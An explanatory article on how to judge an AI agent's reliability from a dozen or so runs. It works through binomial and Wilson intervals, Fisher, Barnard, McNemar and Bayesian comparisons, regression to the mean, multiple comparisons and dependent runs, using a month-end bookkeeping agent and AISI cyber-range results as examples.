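# Judging an AI agent from a few monthly runs: noise, sample size and when to act

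## What a count of monthly successes measures

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. The model plans, calls tools such as a database or an accounting system, reads the results and chooses its next action. Some of the work that companies give to agents comes up only once a month, so a year yields about twelve results from which to judge how good the agent is or whether it has got worse. The main statistical formulas for small counts were in print by the 1930s, but most measurements of how much an AI agent varies from one attempt to the next date from 2025 and 2026.

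Suppose a company uses an agent to close its books each month. The agent matches the bank statements to the ledger, enters anything missing and draws up the month's accounts, and a checker then passes or fails the close. Each close is one run, meaning one complete attempt at the task that ends in success or failure. The agent passes 11 of 12 closes in the first year and 9 of 12 in the second. The same arithmetic applies to a team that tries its agent on a batch of 12 test tasks, changes the model or the instructions, and then repeats the batch.

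The observed success rate is successes divided by runs, which was 92% in year one and 75% in year two. The true success rate is the unknown probability that the agent succeeds on a run with a particular model, particular instructions and tools, and the kind of books this company keeps. The company cares about the true rate because next year's closes depend on it, but it sees only the observed rate. A decline is a fall in the true rate, and an apparent decline is a fall in the observed rate alone.

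### Why identical agents give different results

The distinction matters more because an agent doesn't always do the same thing with the same task. A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how one different token can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result, so that every later step starts from a different state.

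Runs at temperature 0 should be identical, but in practice they often differ. The main cause is varying server load, according to a passage from Thinking Machines Lab that Willison (2025) quotes. A busy server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and a change in the batch's size can change how additions are grouped. Because computers round numbers, a different grouping can produce a different sum. Rounding alone does not explain the variation. In a check included in the lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a graphics processor repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times with exactly equal results.

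These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They tested four models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. The variation disappeared with a 32-bit format.

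A team that runs its own servers can therefore make its results repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely available serving program, with an average slowdown of about 34%. A company that rents its model usually can't turn on such a mode, and the model behind the service can change at any time.

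Even a perfectly deterministic agent could pass the month-end close in some months and fail it in others, because the invoices and the company's database change between runs. No model setting can prevent that. The agent's true success rate would then be the share of months like these that it can handle.

### How much runs vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported issue in a code repository and automated tests check the result. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the program around the model that executes its tool calls) and two temperature settings, one of them zero. They ran each of the twelve configurations on all 500 tasks ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories (full records of single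 attempts).

The best and worst scores of a configuration lay 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart across the ten passes, even though nothing changed between them. One model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% on the simpler scaffold, with single passes ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. In four of the six pairings of model and scaffold, scores varied more at temperature 0 than at the usual setting, and in the other two they varied equally.

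Those scores differ by only a few points because each averages 500 tasks. Results on single tasks vary far more. On the second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an estimated 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five, so five attempts would give both passes and failures on roughly 37% of the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration five times on each of 32 scenarios, and 16 had mixed results. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, includes an expense-reimbursement task that is closer to bookkeeping. The same model scored 0.80 on it in one run and 0.10 in another.

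In the trajectories that Bjarnason and colleagues compared token by token, the median first difference between runs fell within the first 1% of the run. For DeepSWE-preview, it came at the 5th token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. A difference of one word can be enough to change the result. In one example, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to add a method to a component of Django, a web framework. Their first 93 tokens were the same, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

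Stronger models might be more consistent than the three in this experiment, but there is little sign that the problem goes away. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reports that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently. This inconsistency makes small comparisons unreliable. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

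### The binomial model

Suppose that every run succeeds with the same probability p and that the runs do not influence one another. The number of successes in n runs then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k successes) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n runs succeed. The count averages np. Its standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically is from that average, is √(np(1 − p)).

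With twelve runs and a true success rate of 90%, the average is 10.8 successes and the standard deviation is √(12 × 0.9 × 0.1) = √1.08, or about one success. The binomial formula gives a 28% chance of 12 successes, 38% for 11, 23% for 10 and 9% for 9. The chance of eight or fewer is just under 3%.

Dividing the same formula by n gives the standard deviation of the observed rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 8.7 percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues, who warned about noise in benchmark scores, found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points for scores over 500 tasks. A year of monthly closes therefore measures the success rate much less precisely than that benchmark does. Because n is under a square root, halving the noise takes four times as many runs.

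The first assumption can hold even though real months are not equally hard. If each month's difficulty varies at random and independently of the others, the count is still binomial, with p as the average over months. The second assumption is shakier because successive months can share a cause of failure.

### From the observed rate back to the true one

The binomial formula gives the probability of each count when the true rate is known. Because the company knows only the count, it needs a way to estimate the true rate. The standard tool is the confidence interval, a range computed by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true rate at a stated frequency, usually 95%. That percentage describes the method over those repetitions; any single interval either contains the true rate or doesn't, and nobody can tell which from the interval alone.

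Textbooks usually give the normal interval, which relies on the fact that averages of many results approach a bell-shaped curve. It is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 times √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of runs. For 11 successes in 12 runs, the square root is 0.080 and the margin is 16 percentage points, so the interval runs from 76% to 107%, even though a success rate can't exceed 100%. The result is arguably worse for 12 of 12, because the margin shrinks to zero, which wrongly implies that twelve passes prove the agent never fails.

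The Wilson interval, which E. B. Wilson published in 1927, avoids both faults. The normal formula computes the standard deviation once, at the observed rate. Wilson's method takes each possible true rate in turn, computes the standard deviation at that rate, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 standard deviations of it. For 11 of 12, a true rate of 65% just survives: its standard deviation is 13.8 points, so results up to 92.0% are within reach, and the agent scored 91.7%. A true rate of 64% does not survive. Solving for the two end points gives, with z = 1.96:

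(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Observed rate | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 76% to 100% |
| 11 of 12 | 92% | 76% to 107% | 65% to 99% |
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 51% to 99% | 47% to 91% |

Year one's results are therefore consistent with an excellent agent or with one that fails a third of its closes. Year two's results fit any true success rate from about 50% to 91%.

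The binomial model can show how often each interval contains the true rate. Let the true rate be 90% again. The normal interval contains 90% when the agent passes 8, 9, 10 or 11 closes, which happens in 71% of years, well below the intended 95%. The Wilson interval contains 90% when the agent passes 9 to 12 closes, which happens in 97% of years.

Only the Bayesian approach supports the common reading of a 95% interval, that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. This approach treats the unknown rate as having a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution that describes what one believes about the rate before seeing the data. It may be flat, giving every rate from 0 to 100% the same weight, or it may build in earlier experience. Updating the prior on the data gives the posterior. An interval that holds 95% of the posterior, called a credible interval, has a 95%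 probability of containing the true rate if one accepts the prior.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods by simulation (the CLT, or central limit theorem, is the basis for the normal interval). They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 artificial sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate in these 80,000 sets. The 95% normal interval contained it too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 results. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to imitate repetition, also contained it too rarely in small sets. Wilson intervals and credible intervals from a flat prior stayed close to the stated level at every size. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method from 1934, always contains the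 true rate at least as often as stated, but is wider than it needs to be.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small sets. Their simulation drew its true rates from the same prior that the Bayesian intervals assumed, which could have given those intervals an advantage. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals became too wide in small sets but generally contained the true rate at least as often as the normal-approximation intervals did. The Wilson interval assumes no prior, which makes it the simpler choice for a single year's closes.

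### The p-value and the likelihood ratio

An interval describes one record. Setting two records side by side calls for other quantities, and two of them are easy to confuse.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing had changed. Because this probability assumes no change, a p-value of 5% does not mean a 5% chance that nothing changed.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the prior odds between the two hypotheses by this ratio gives the posterior odds.

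## Is 11 out of 12, then 9 out of 12, a decline?

The bookkeeping agent passed two fewer closes in its second year than in its first. Standard methods of comparing the two counts give seemingly contradictory results, including p-values of 0.59 and 0.07, an 84% probability that the true rate fell, and odds of 1.7 to 1 in favour of no change. These figures are all calculated correctly, and they differ because each is the answer to a different question. All of them assume independent runs, as the binomial model does.

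### What an unchanged agent would do

Suppose first that the agent's true success rate was the same in both years. The best single estimate of that rate pools the two years: 20 successes in 24 runs, or 83%. At that rate, the binomial formula gives a 20% chance that an unchanged agent would have at least two fewer successes in year two than in year one.

Year one's count is just as noisy as year two's, and its 95% Wilson interval reaches down to 65%, so the company has no particular reason to assume that the true success rate is 11/12. Making that assumption gives a smaller figure, a 7% chance of nine or fewer successes in year two, which looks like fairly strong evidence of a decline. But the chance rises to 44% if the true rate is 80% and falls to 2% if it is 95%.

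A one-sample test of 9 out of 12 against a fixed rate of 92% would be valid if the 92% came from much more data, such as several hundred earlier closes of the same kind. But it comes from only twelve runs, so the comparison has to allow for noise in both counts.

### Fisher's exact test

The 20% figure still depends on the guess that the true rate is exactly 20/24. Ronald Fisher's exact test avoids this guess because it treats the total number of failures as fixed and is based only on how they are split between the two years.

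The agent made 12 runs in each of two years and failed 4 of the 24. If the agent did not change, every set of 4 runs was equally likely to be the 4 that failed. There are C(24, 4) = 10,626 such sets, and C(12, k) × C(12, 4 − k) of them have k failures in year two.

| Failures in year two | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 2,640 | 24.8% |
| 2 | 4,356 | 41.0% |
| 3 | 2,640 | 24.8% |
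| 4 | 495 | 4.7% |

The company saw three failures in year two, so the one-sided p-value is the probability of three or more, (2,640 + 495) / 10,626 = 0.295. The two-sided p-value also includes equally lopsided splits in the other direction, which doubles the probability to 0.59.

The one-sided value suits a company that decided beforehand to look only for declines, and the two-sided value suits one that would have been just as interested in an improvement. By convention, analysts call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%, and both values here are well above that.

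Fisher's test is conservative with small counts, meaning that when it is set to give false alarms at most 5% of the time, it gives them much less often. Once the total number of failures is fixed, they can be split between the two years in only a few ways, so the p-value moves in large jumps. With four failures in all, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.047, when all four fall in year two. If the true success rate is 20/24 in both years, the one-sided test gives a false alarm in only 1.7% of comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues also found the test conservative in their simulations, where intervals derived from it were wider than necessary, especially for small sets.

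### Barnard, Boschloo and the size of fall that would count

In 1945, George Barnard proposed a less cautious test that doesn't treat the total number of failures as fixed. For every success rate the two months could share, it computes the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The largest of these probabilities is the p-value. A result usually counts as more extreme when the difference between the two observed rates is larger relative to its standard error. R. D. Boschloo's 1970 version works the same way but ranks results by their Fisher p-values.

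For 11 successes followed by 9, both tests give p-values of 0.17 one-sided and 0.34 two-sided. The one-sided figure is a little below the 20% computed earlier because it includes only results that are at least as strong evidence of a decline as the one observed. It excludes a fall from 9 to 7, which is weaker evidence than a fall from 11 to 9 because counts vary more when the true rate is nearer 50%.

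Statisticians have disagreed since the 1940s about which approach is better. Defenders of Fisher's test argue that the total number of failures gives almost no information about whether the rate changed, so an analyst loses little by holding it fixed. Critics object that the company set only the number of closes in advance, at twelve a year, and the number of failures was left to chance. The choice matters for some larger falls, but not for a second count of 9. In each row below, year one has 11 successes out of 12, and Boschloo's test gives the same values as Barnard's.

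| Successes in year two | Fisher, one-sided | Fisher, two-sided | Barnard, one-sided | Barnard, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

By Fisher's test, the second count must fall to 6 for the decline to be significant at the 5% level one-sided, and to 5 two-sided. By Barnard's test, it must fall to 7 one-sided and 6 two-sided. With either test, the agent would have to fail about half its closes before the counts alone showed a significant decline. A company should choose its test before seeing the second year's results, so that it can't pick the one that gives the answer it prefers.

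### How large the decline could be

To estimate the size of a change, the company needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two true rates, because a p-value doesn't measure it. The normal-approximation interval is unreliable here too when sets are small. Bowyer and colleagues mention a better method that Robert Newcombe published in 1998 but note that it is harder to implement.

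Newcombe's method combines the two years' Wilson intervals to put a range around the observed fall of 16.7 percentage points. Year one's true rate could be as low as 64.6%, which is 27.1 points below its observed rate, and year two's could be as high as 91.1%, which is 16.1 points above its observed rate. Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once, so the method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, √(27.1² + 16.1²) = 31.5. Subtracting 31.5 from 16.7 gives −14.8, a gain of about 15 points. The other two ends of the Wilson intervals give √(6.8² + 28.2²) = 29.0, and adding that to 16.7 gives a fall of about 46 points.

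The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 15-point improvement to a 46-point decline. A true fall from 90% to 60%, which would be a serious problem for a company's accounts, lies well inside this interval. To conclude that the agent hasn't got materially worse, the company would need an interval that excludes every decline it cares about. A test with so few runs has low power and would often give a high p-value even after a real decline, so a non-significant result doesn't mean there was no decline.

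### An 84% chance of a decline, and odds that favour no change

The Bayesian approach directly gives the probability that the true rate fell. With a flat prior for each year, the posterior mean is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that year's record. That is 12/14, or 86%, for year one and 10/14, or 71%, for year two. Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing a few thousand pairs of rates from the two posteriors and counting how often one is above the other. For these counts, the exact probability that year two's true rate is lower is 84%.

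This probability is closely related to Fisher's p-value. Altham showed in 1969, as Bowyer and colleagues note, that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with deliberately pessimistic priors. In this example, those priors add one imaginary failure to year one and one imaginary success to year two, both of which make a decline look less likely. The posterior probability that the rate did not fall is then 0.295, the same as the one-sided p-value, so a decline still has a probability of about 70%.

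A Bayes factor, by contrast, seems to favor no change. It is a likelihood ratio that averages the probability of the data over the range of rates each hypothesis allows. The hypothesis of no change has a single rate for both years, with a flat prior, and gives 11 successes followed by 9 a probability of about 1 in 101. The rival hypothesis has two unrelated rates, each with its own flat prior. Every count from 0 to 12 is then equally probable in each year, so any pair of counts has a probability of 1/13 × 1/13, or 1 in 169. The data are therefore about 1.7 times (169/101) as probable if nothing changed.

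Both results are right. The 84% is the probability that the true rate fell, assuming that it changed. The calculation builds in that assumption because it draws the two rates independently from continuous distributions, so they never match exactly. The Bayes factor compares some change with none, and it allows for the two rates being exactly equal.

Suppose the company starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent's underlying rate stayed the same and that the two months' rates are unrelated. After seeing the counts, it should assign a 63% probability to no change, 31% to a decline and 6% to an improvement. If the rate did change, the probability that it declined is still 84%.

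The 1.7 also depends on what "change" means. The hypothesis of two unrelated rates gives weight to extreme cases, such as an agent that goes from 20% to 90%, under which the actual counts would be very unlikely. If the hypothesis of change allows only falls, the Bayes factor is almost exactly 1, so the data support neither hypothesis over the other. A hypothesis of modest declines would do only slightly better. Even the best-fitting pair of rates, 11/12 and then 9/12, makes the data only 1.9 times as probable as the best-fitting single rate.

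The right figure depends on what the company knows about changes to the agent. If it ran the same model with the same instructions on similar books, the underlying success rate plausibly stayed the same or nearly the same, and the 84% overstates the case for a decline. If it knows that the provider replaced the model in January, the rate almost certainly changed, and the 84% is more appropriate. A known cause of failures would raise the prior odds of a decline further. The counts add very little evidence in any of these cases.

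### When both batches use the same tasks

So far, the runs in year one have not been matched with individual runs in year two, which is right for real closes because this March's books differ from last March's. But a team that runs its agent on twelve fixed test tasks, changes the model and repeats the same tasks can make a paired comparison, task by task.

The standard method is McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose result changed. Tasks that passed both times or failed both times give no evidence about the direction of a change. If the two versions are equally good, each changed task is as likely to be a loss (a pass that became a failure) as a gain.

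Suppose the agent lost two tasks and gained none. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance that both changes would be losses is ½ × ½ = 0.25. This is the one-sided p-value, and the two-sided value is 0.5. The agent could also have gone from 11 to 9 by losing three tasks and gaining the one it had failed, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.63. With no gains, it would have to lose six tasks for the decline to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, or five in a one-sided test. Pairing the results by task removes the noise from drawing easier or harder tasks, but two changed results still provide little information. A lost task also doesn't prove that the new version is worse at that task, since even an unchanged agent's results vary.

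McNemar's exact test is overly conservative, like Fisher's. A common remedy is the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For two losses and no gains, the two-sided mid-p value is 0.25. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared the two versions by simulation. The simulated systems had pass rates from 2% to 98% and varying agreement from task to task, with 300 repetitions of each combination.

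When the two systems were equally good and the set had 20 tasks, the exact test raised a false alarm 0.3% of the time and the mid-p version 0.9%, against an intended 5%. At 100 tasks the figures were 1.8% and 3.2%. Over all the sizes and effects in the simulation, the mid-p version detected 33% of the real differences, against 28% for the exact test. Samples from real benchmark results showed the same pattern. Unlike the exact test, the mid-p version doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate of 5% or less. Its rate in the worst setting was 8.7%, although that figure is imprecise because it is based on 300 repetitions. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version for pass-or-fail results.

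The paper also covers intervals for the difference between paired success rates. With 15 tasks, ordinary bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so only 63% of the time. Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price, whose intervals contained it 99% of the time with the same number of tasks. The method adds one imaginary loss and one imaginary gain before computing a normal-approximation interval. For two losses and no gains in twelve tasks, it gives a range from a 13-point gain to a 41-point fall. This is narrower than Newcombe's interval for unpaired runs, but not by enough to change a decision.

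Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired results. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett-Price interval ran much faster and had better worst-case coverage, though both methods' average coverage was close to or above the intended level. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks. A batch of twelve falls below that limit, though the paper calls the limit only loosely informed by the simulations.

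### Three completions in ten, then six in ten

Official evaluations of the most capable models also include comparisons this small. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks in simulated computer networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later saved version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

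The completion rate doubled, from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, but chance could explain the difference. Fisher's test works here as it did for the closes. The 9 completions could fall among the 20 attempts in C(20, 9) = 167,960 ways, and in 31,060 of these the newer checkpoint has six or more. The one-sided p-value is therefore 0.18, and the two-sided value is 0.37. Newcombe's interval for the change runs from a 12-point fall to a 60-point gain. With flat priors, the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher true rate is 90%, subject to the same reservation as the 84% for the bookkeeping agent.

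If the grading was correct, the first completion showed that the model can do the whole attack under these conditions. One success proves that the true rate is above zero, so no significance test is needed. Ten attempts with each checkpoint are not enough to establish that the newer one completes the attack more often, because that claim compares two unknown rates.

A model that fails every attempt at a range may still be able to complete it. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. On AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", the newer checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so it can complete the range. The earlier checkpoint never completed it, but if it also had ten attempts, the two-sided p-value for the difference would be 0.21, so its failures could have been bad luck.

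Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint is stronger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, from a "much stronger" version released in April. That judgement draws on more than one range, and it makes a real improvement more believable than the ten-attempt counts alone do. For comparison, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later post reports 3 of 10, a difference with a two-sided p-value of 1.

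A dozen runs can be enough when the difference is large. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that on a harder AISI range called "Zero Energy", GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even if the older model had made only two attempts and failed both, comparing that with 12 successes in 12 would give a two-sided p-value of 0.01. The pass counts can't show which Astra model is better, since neither failed a completed run. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median running time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

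## How an unchanged agent can look worse

The 20% chance that an unchanged agent loses at least two successes in its second year applies only if the company chose the agent and the two periods before seeing any results. The runs must also have been independent, and the grading, the computers and the difficulty of the closes must have stayed the same. When one of these conditions fails, an unchanged agent can look worse much more often.

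### An agent chosen for its good year

Suppose the company tried several agents and kept this one because it passed 11 of 12 closes. A count that high usually reflects some luck as well as skill, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next year. This effect is called regression to the mean, where a result picked for being extreme tends to be followed by a less extreme one.

The size of the effect depends on how good comparable agents are. Suppose their true success rates follow a Beta(8, 2) distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. As a prior, it counts as much as 8 earlier successes and 2 earlier failures. Adding the agent's 11 successes and 1 failure gives a posterior of Beta(19, 3). The best estimate of the agent's true rate is the posterior mean, 19/22 or 86%, which is about halfway between the agent's own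 92% and the group's 80%.

Averaging the binomial probabilities over this posterior gives a forecast for year two. If the agent doesn't change, its count has a 46% chance of falling below 11 and a 24% chance of rising to 12. The chance of nine or fewer is also about 24%, compared with 7% if 11/12 is treated as the true rate.

If comparable agents had nearly the same success rate, even more of the agent's good year would be due to luck. A Beta(80, 20) distribution has the same mean of 80% but a standard deviation of only 4 points. With that prior, the agent's expected rate is 81% and the chance of nine or fewer successes is 40%. A company can roughly estimate the spread from other agents' records on similar work. It can also avoid the problem by using one set of runs to choose the agent and another to measure its baseline.

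Regression to the mean also makes weak agents seem to improve. Under the Beta(8, 2) prior, an agent that passed 6 of 12 closes has an expected pass rate of 64%, so it should average 7.6 passes the next year. A team that rewrites its worst agent's instructions will on average see better results even if the new instructions make no difference.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes testing two configurations of a coding agent. One led by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, and by 0.300 on one of those tasks. When she ran the family three more times with each configuration, both scored 0.800 on that task every time. The overall difference shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% interval that included zero. The original lead had come from one unusually low score by the trailing configuration.

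### Twenty tasks instead of one

A company that uses agents for its accounts probably also uses them for other monthly work, such as payroll or supplier statements. Suppose it has twenty such task types, each run twelve times a year with a constant true success rate of 83%. If the results are independent, some of the twenty will almost certainly look worse.

| Fall in successes from year one to year two | Chance for one task type | Average number among 20 | Chance of at least one among 20 |
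|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 20% | 4.0 | 99% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.6 | 82% |
| 4 or more | 3% | 0.5 | 41% |

About four other task types will rise by two or more, but the company probably won't discuss those. If the company noticed the month-end close because it had the largest fall of the twenty, the relevant probability is the one in the last column, not 20%. The same problem arises when an analyst splits one task's record in many ways, for example by supplier, currency or type of error, and reports the split with the biggest fall.

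The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With twenty comparisons, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%. If a task type had 11 successes in the first year, it would have to fall to 3 in the second before Fisher's one-sided test gave a p-value below that threshold. The correction protects against false alarms but would miss almost any decline a company is likely to see. Rerunning the suspect task type is usually more informative, because the new results played no part in singling it out.

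If the same model does all twenty tasks, the company should also compare the annual totals. An unchanged set of agents would average 200 successes in 240 runs, and the difference between two years' totals would have a standard deviation of about 8. If every task type lost two successes, the total would fall by 40, or about five standard deviations. So a decline that can't be established from any single task's record may be obvious in the total. A shared cause of failure, such as a bad week at the model provider, would make the total noisier than calculated here.

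### Periods chosen after the results

An analyst can also choose which months to look at. Suppose the agent fails in March and April, and someone asks what went wrong in the spring. Those failures are surprising only if somebody had a reason to pick the spring beforehand. An agent with a true success rate of 83% has a 7% chance of failing at least twice in any three months fixed in advance, but over two years it has a 61% chance of failing at least twice within some three consecutive months.

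Choosing the start date has a similar effect. The company might compare "the twelve months since March" with the twelve months before, because the trouble seemed to begin in March. The later period is then certain to start with a failure. It has a 57% chance of containing nine or fewer successes, compared with 32% for a year whose start the company had fixed in advance. A fair test would leave out March and April and count only the closes that came after someone raised the question.

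Overlapping periods cause a different error. The twelve months to December and the twelve months to January share eleven closes, so their counts can differ by at most one. If the count is 9 in both December and January, the second figure mostly repeats the evidence in the first. Each failure also stays in the twelve-month count for a year. The failures in March and April would lower the reported rate by 17 points in eleven successive monthly reports, which can look like a long slump even if every later close passes.

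Testing such a rolling count every month adds many more chances of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) reran a common rolling-window test after every new observation in streams of results where nothing had changed. The test gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams.

### Why small samples seem convincing

People tend to expect a small sample to resemble the process that produced it, even after training in statistics. Tversky and Kahneman's *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1982, reprinted from 1971) describes a question they asked people at meetings of mathematical psychologists and of the American Psychological Association. An experiment on 20 subjects has given a significant result, with z = 2.23, so the effect is 2.23 standard errors from zero. The experimenter now tests 10 more subjects. What is the probability that the new group's result will be significant on its own in a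 one-tailed test?

The median answer was 85%, but the correct figure is 47%, even if the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested. Halving the number of subjects lowers the average z to 2.23/√2, or 1.58, and a one-tailed test needs 1.645. If the experimenter followed up this result only because it was significant, the true effect is probably smaller than it looked, and the chance of success is even lower.

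*Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) reports a similar error in experiments that rewarded accurate answers. Participants overestimated how often a short series of coin flips would split evenly between heads and tails. A manager with the same intuition would expect an agent with a true pass rate of 83% to pass ten closes every year. The agent would pass exactly ten in only 30% of years, so many ordinary years would seem to need an explanation.

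The participants made the opposite mistake with large samples, underestimating how likely such samples were to come out close to an even split. So a manager might trust twelve closes too much and a test of several hundred runs too little.

### Months that are not independent

Twelve monthly closes provide twelve independent observations only if a failure in one month doesn't make a failure in another more likely. Two months may share a model version, a supplier's badly formatted invoices or an error in the opening balances. Failures then tend to cluster, so the annual count varies more than the binomial model predicts.

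A standard formula gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information as the dependent runs actually made:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs in each group that shares a cause, and r is the correlation between two results in the same group. Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. Each result has a variance of p(1 − p) and a covariance of r × p(1 − p) with each of the m − 1 other results in its group, so the variance of the total is the binomial variance multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r.

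Suppose conditions such as the model version or the invoice format last for four months and then change, and results within each four-month group have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so twelve closes give about as much information as 6.3 independent ones (12/1.9). The Wilson interval for year one's 11 successes widens from 65–99% to 53–99%. By a normal approximation, the chance that an agent with the same average success rate in both years has at least two fewer successes in year two rises from 20% to about 28%.

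The twelve closes count as twelve independent runs if r = 0 but as only three if r = 1, because all four closes in a group then give the same result. A company can't estimate r reliably from a year of closes, but it can repeat the calculation with a few plausible values (0.1 gives 9.2 effective runs and 0.5 gives 4.8) and check whether its conclusion holds.

Ignoring dependence can make differences look significant even in large tests. Jarmak cites a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared one score from each of two identical systems. At a 5% threshold, they found significant differences in up to 26% of comparisons. The test described the two runs correctly, but with only one run per system, it couldn't separate a difference between the systems from the luck of a run.

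### Errors that carry over

An agent's monthly bookkeeping results depend on each other because each month's close starts from the ledger the last one left behind. The AI company Penrose measured the effect with AccountingBench, which asks models to close the books of a real software company over one year of its financial data. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the researchers as finding that, after the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those calculated by human accountants. Errors then accumulated in all the models' books, and by the end of the year overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

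The models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before they had fully interpreted the source data. They then had trouble correcting these entries and eventually stopped trying, which added new errors to the old ones. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may make fewer such errors, but any agent that works from its own earlier records can have the same problem.

The agent's true success rate falls during the year even though its model and instructions stay the same, because it starts the December close with worse books than it had in January. The binomial model doesn't fit this case because it gives every month the same success rate and ignores the order of the results. Suppose an agent fails three times in a year, in October, November and December. It has succeeded in 9 of 12 months, the same count as if the failures were scattered through the year. But if the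 order were random, the chance of all three failures falling in those last three months would be 1 in 220, and the chance of three failures in a row anywhere in the year would be 10 in 220, or 4.5%.

Scattered failures suggest that about nine of the next twelve closes will pass, but if errors have carried over, the January close will probably fail too unless somebody corrects the ledger first. The company can check which is happening by running the December close several times from the agent's own November ledger and several times from a copy that an accountant has corrected. If the agent passes mainly with the corrected copy, the inherited errors are the likely cause.

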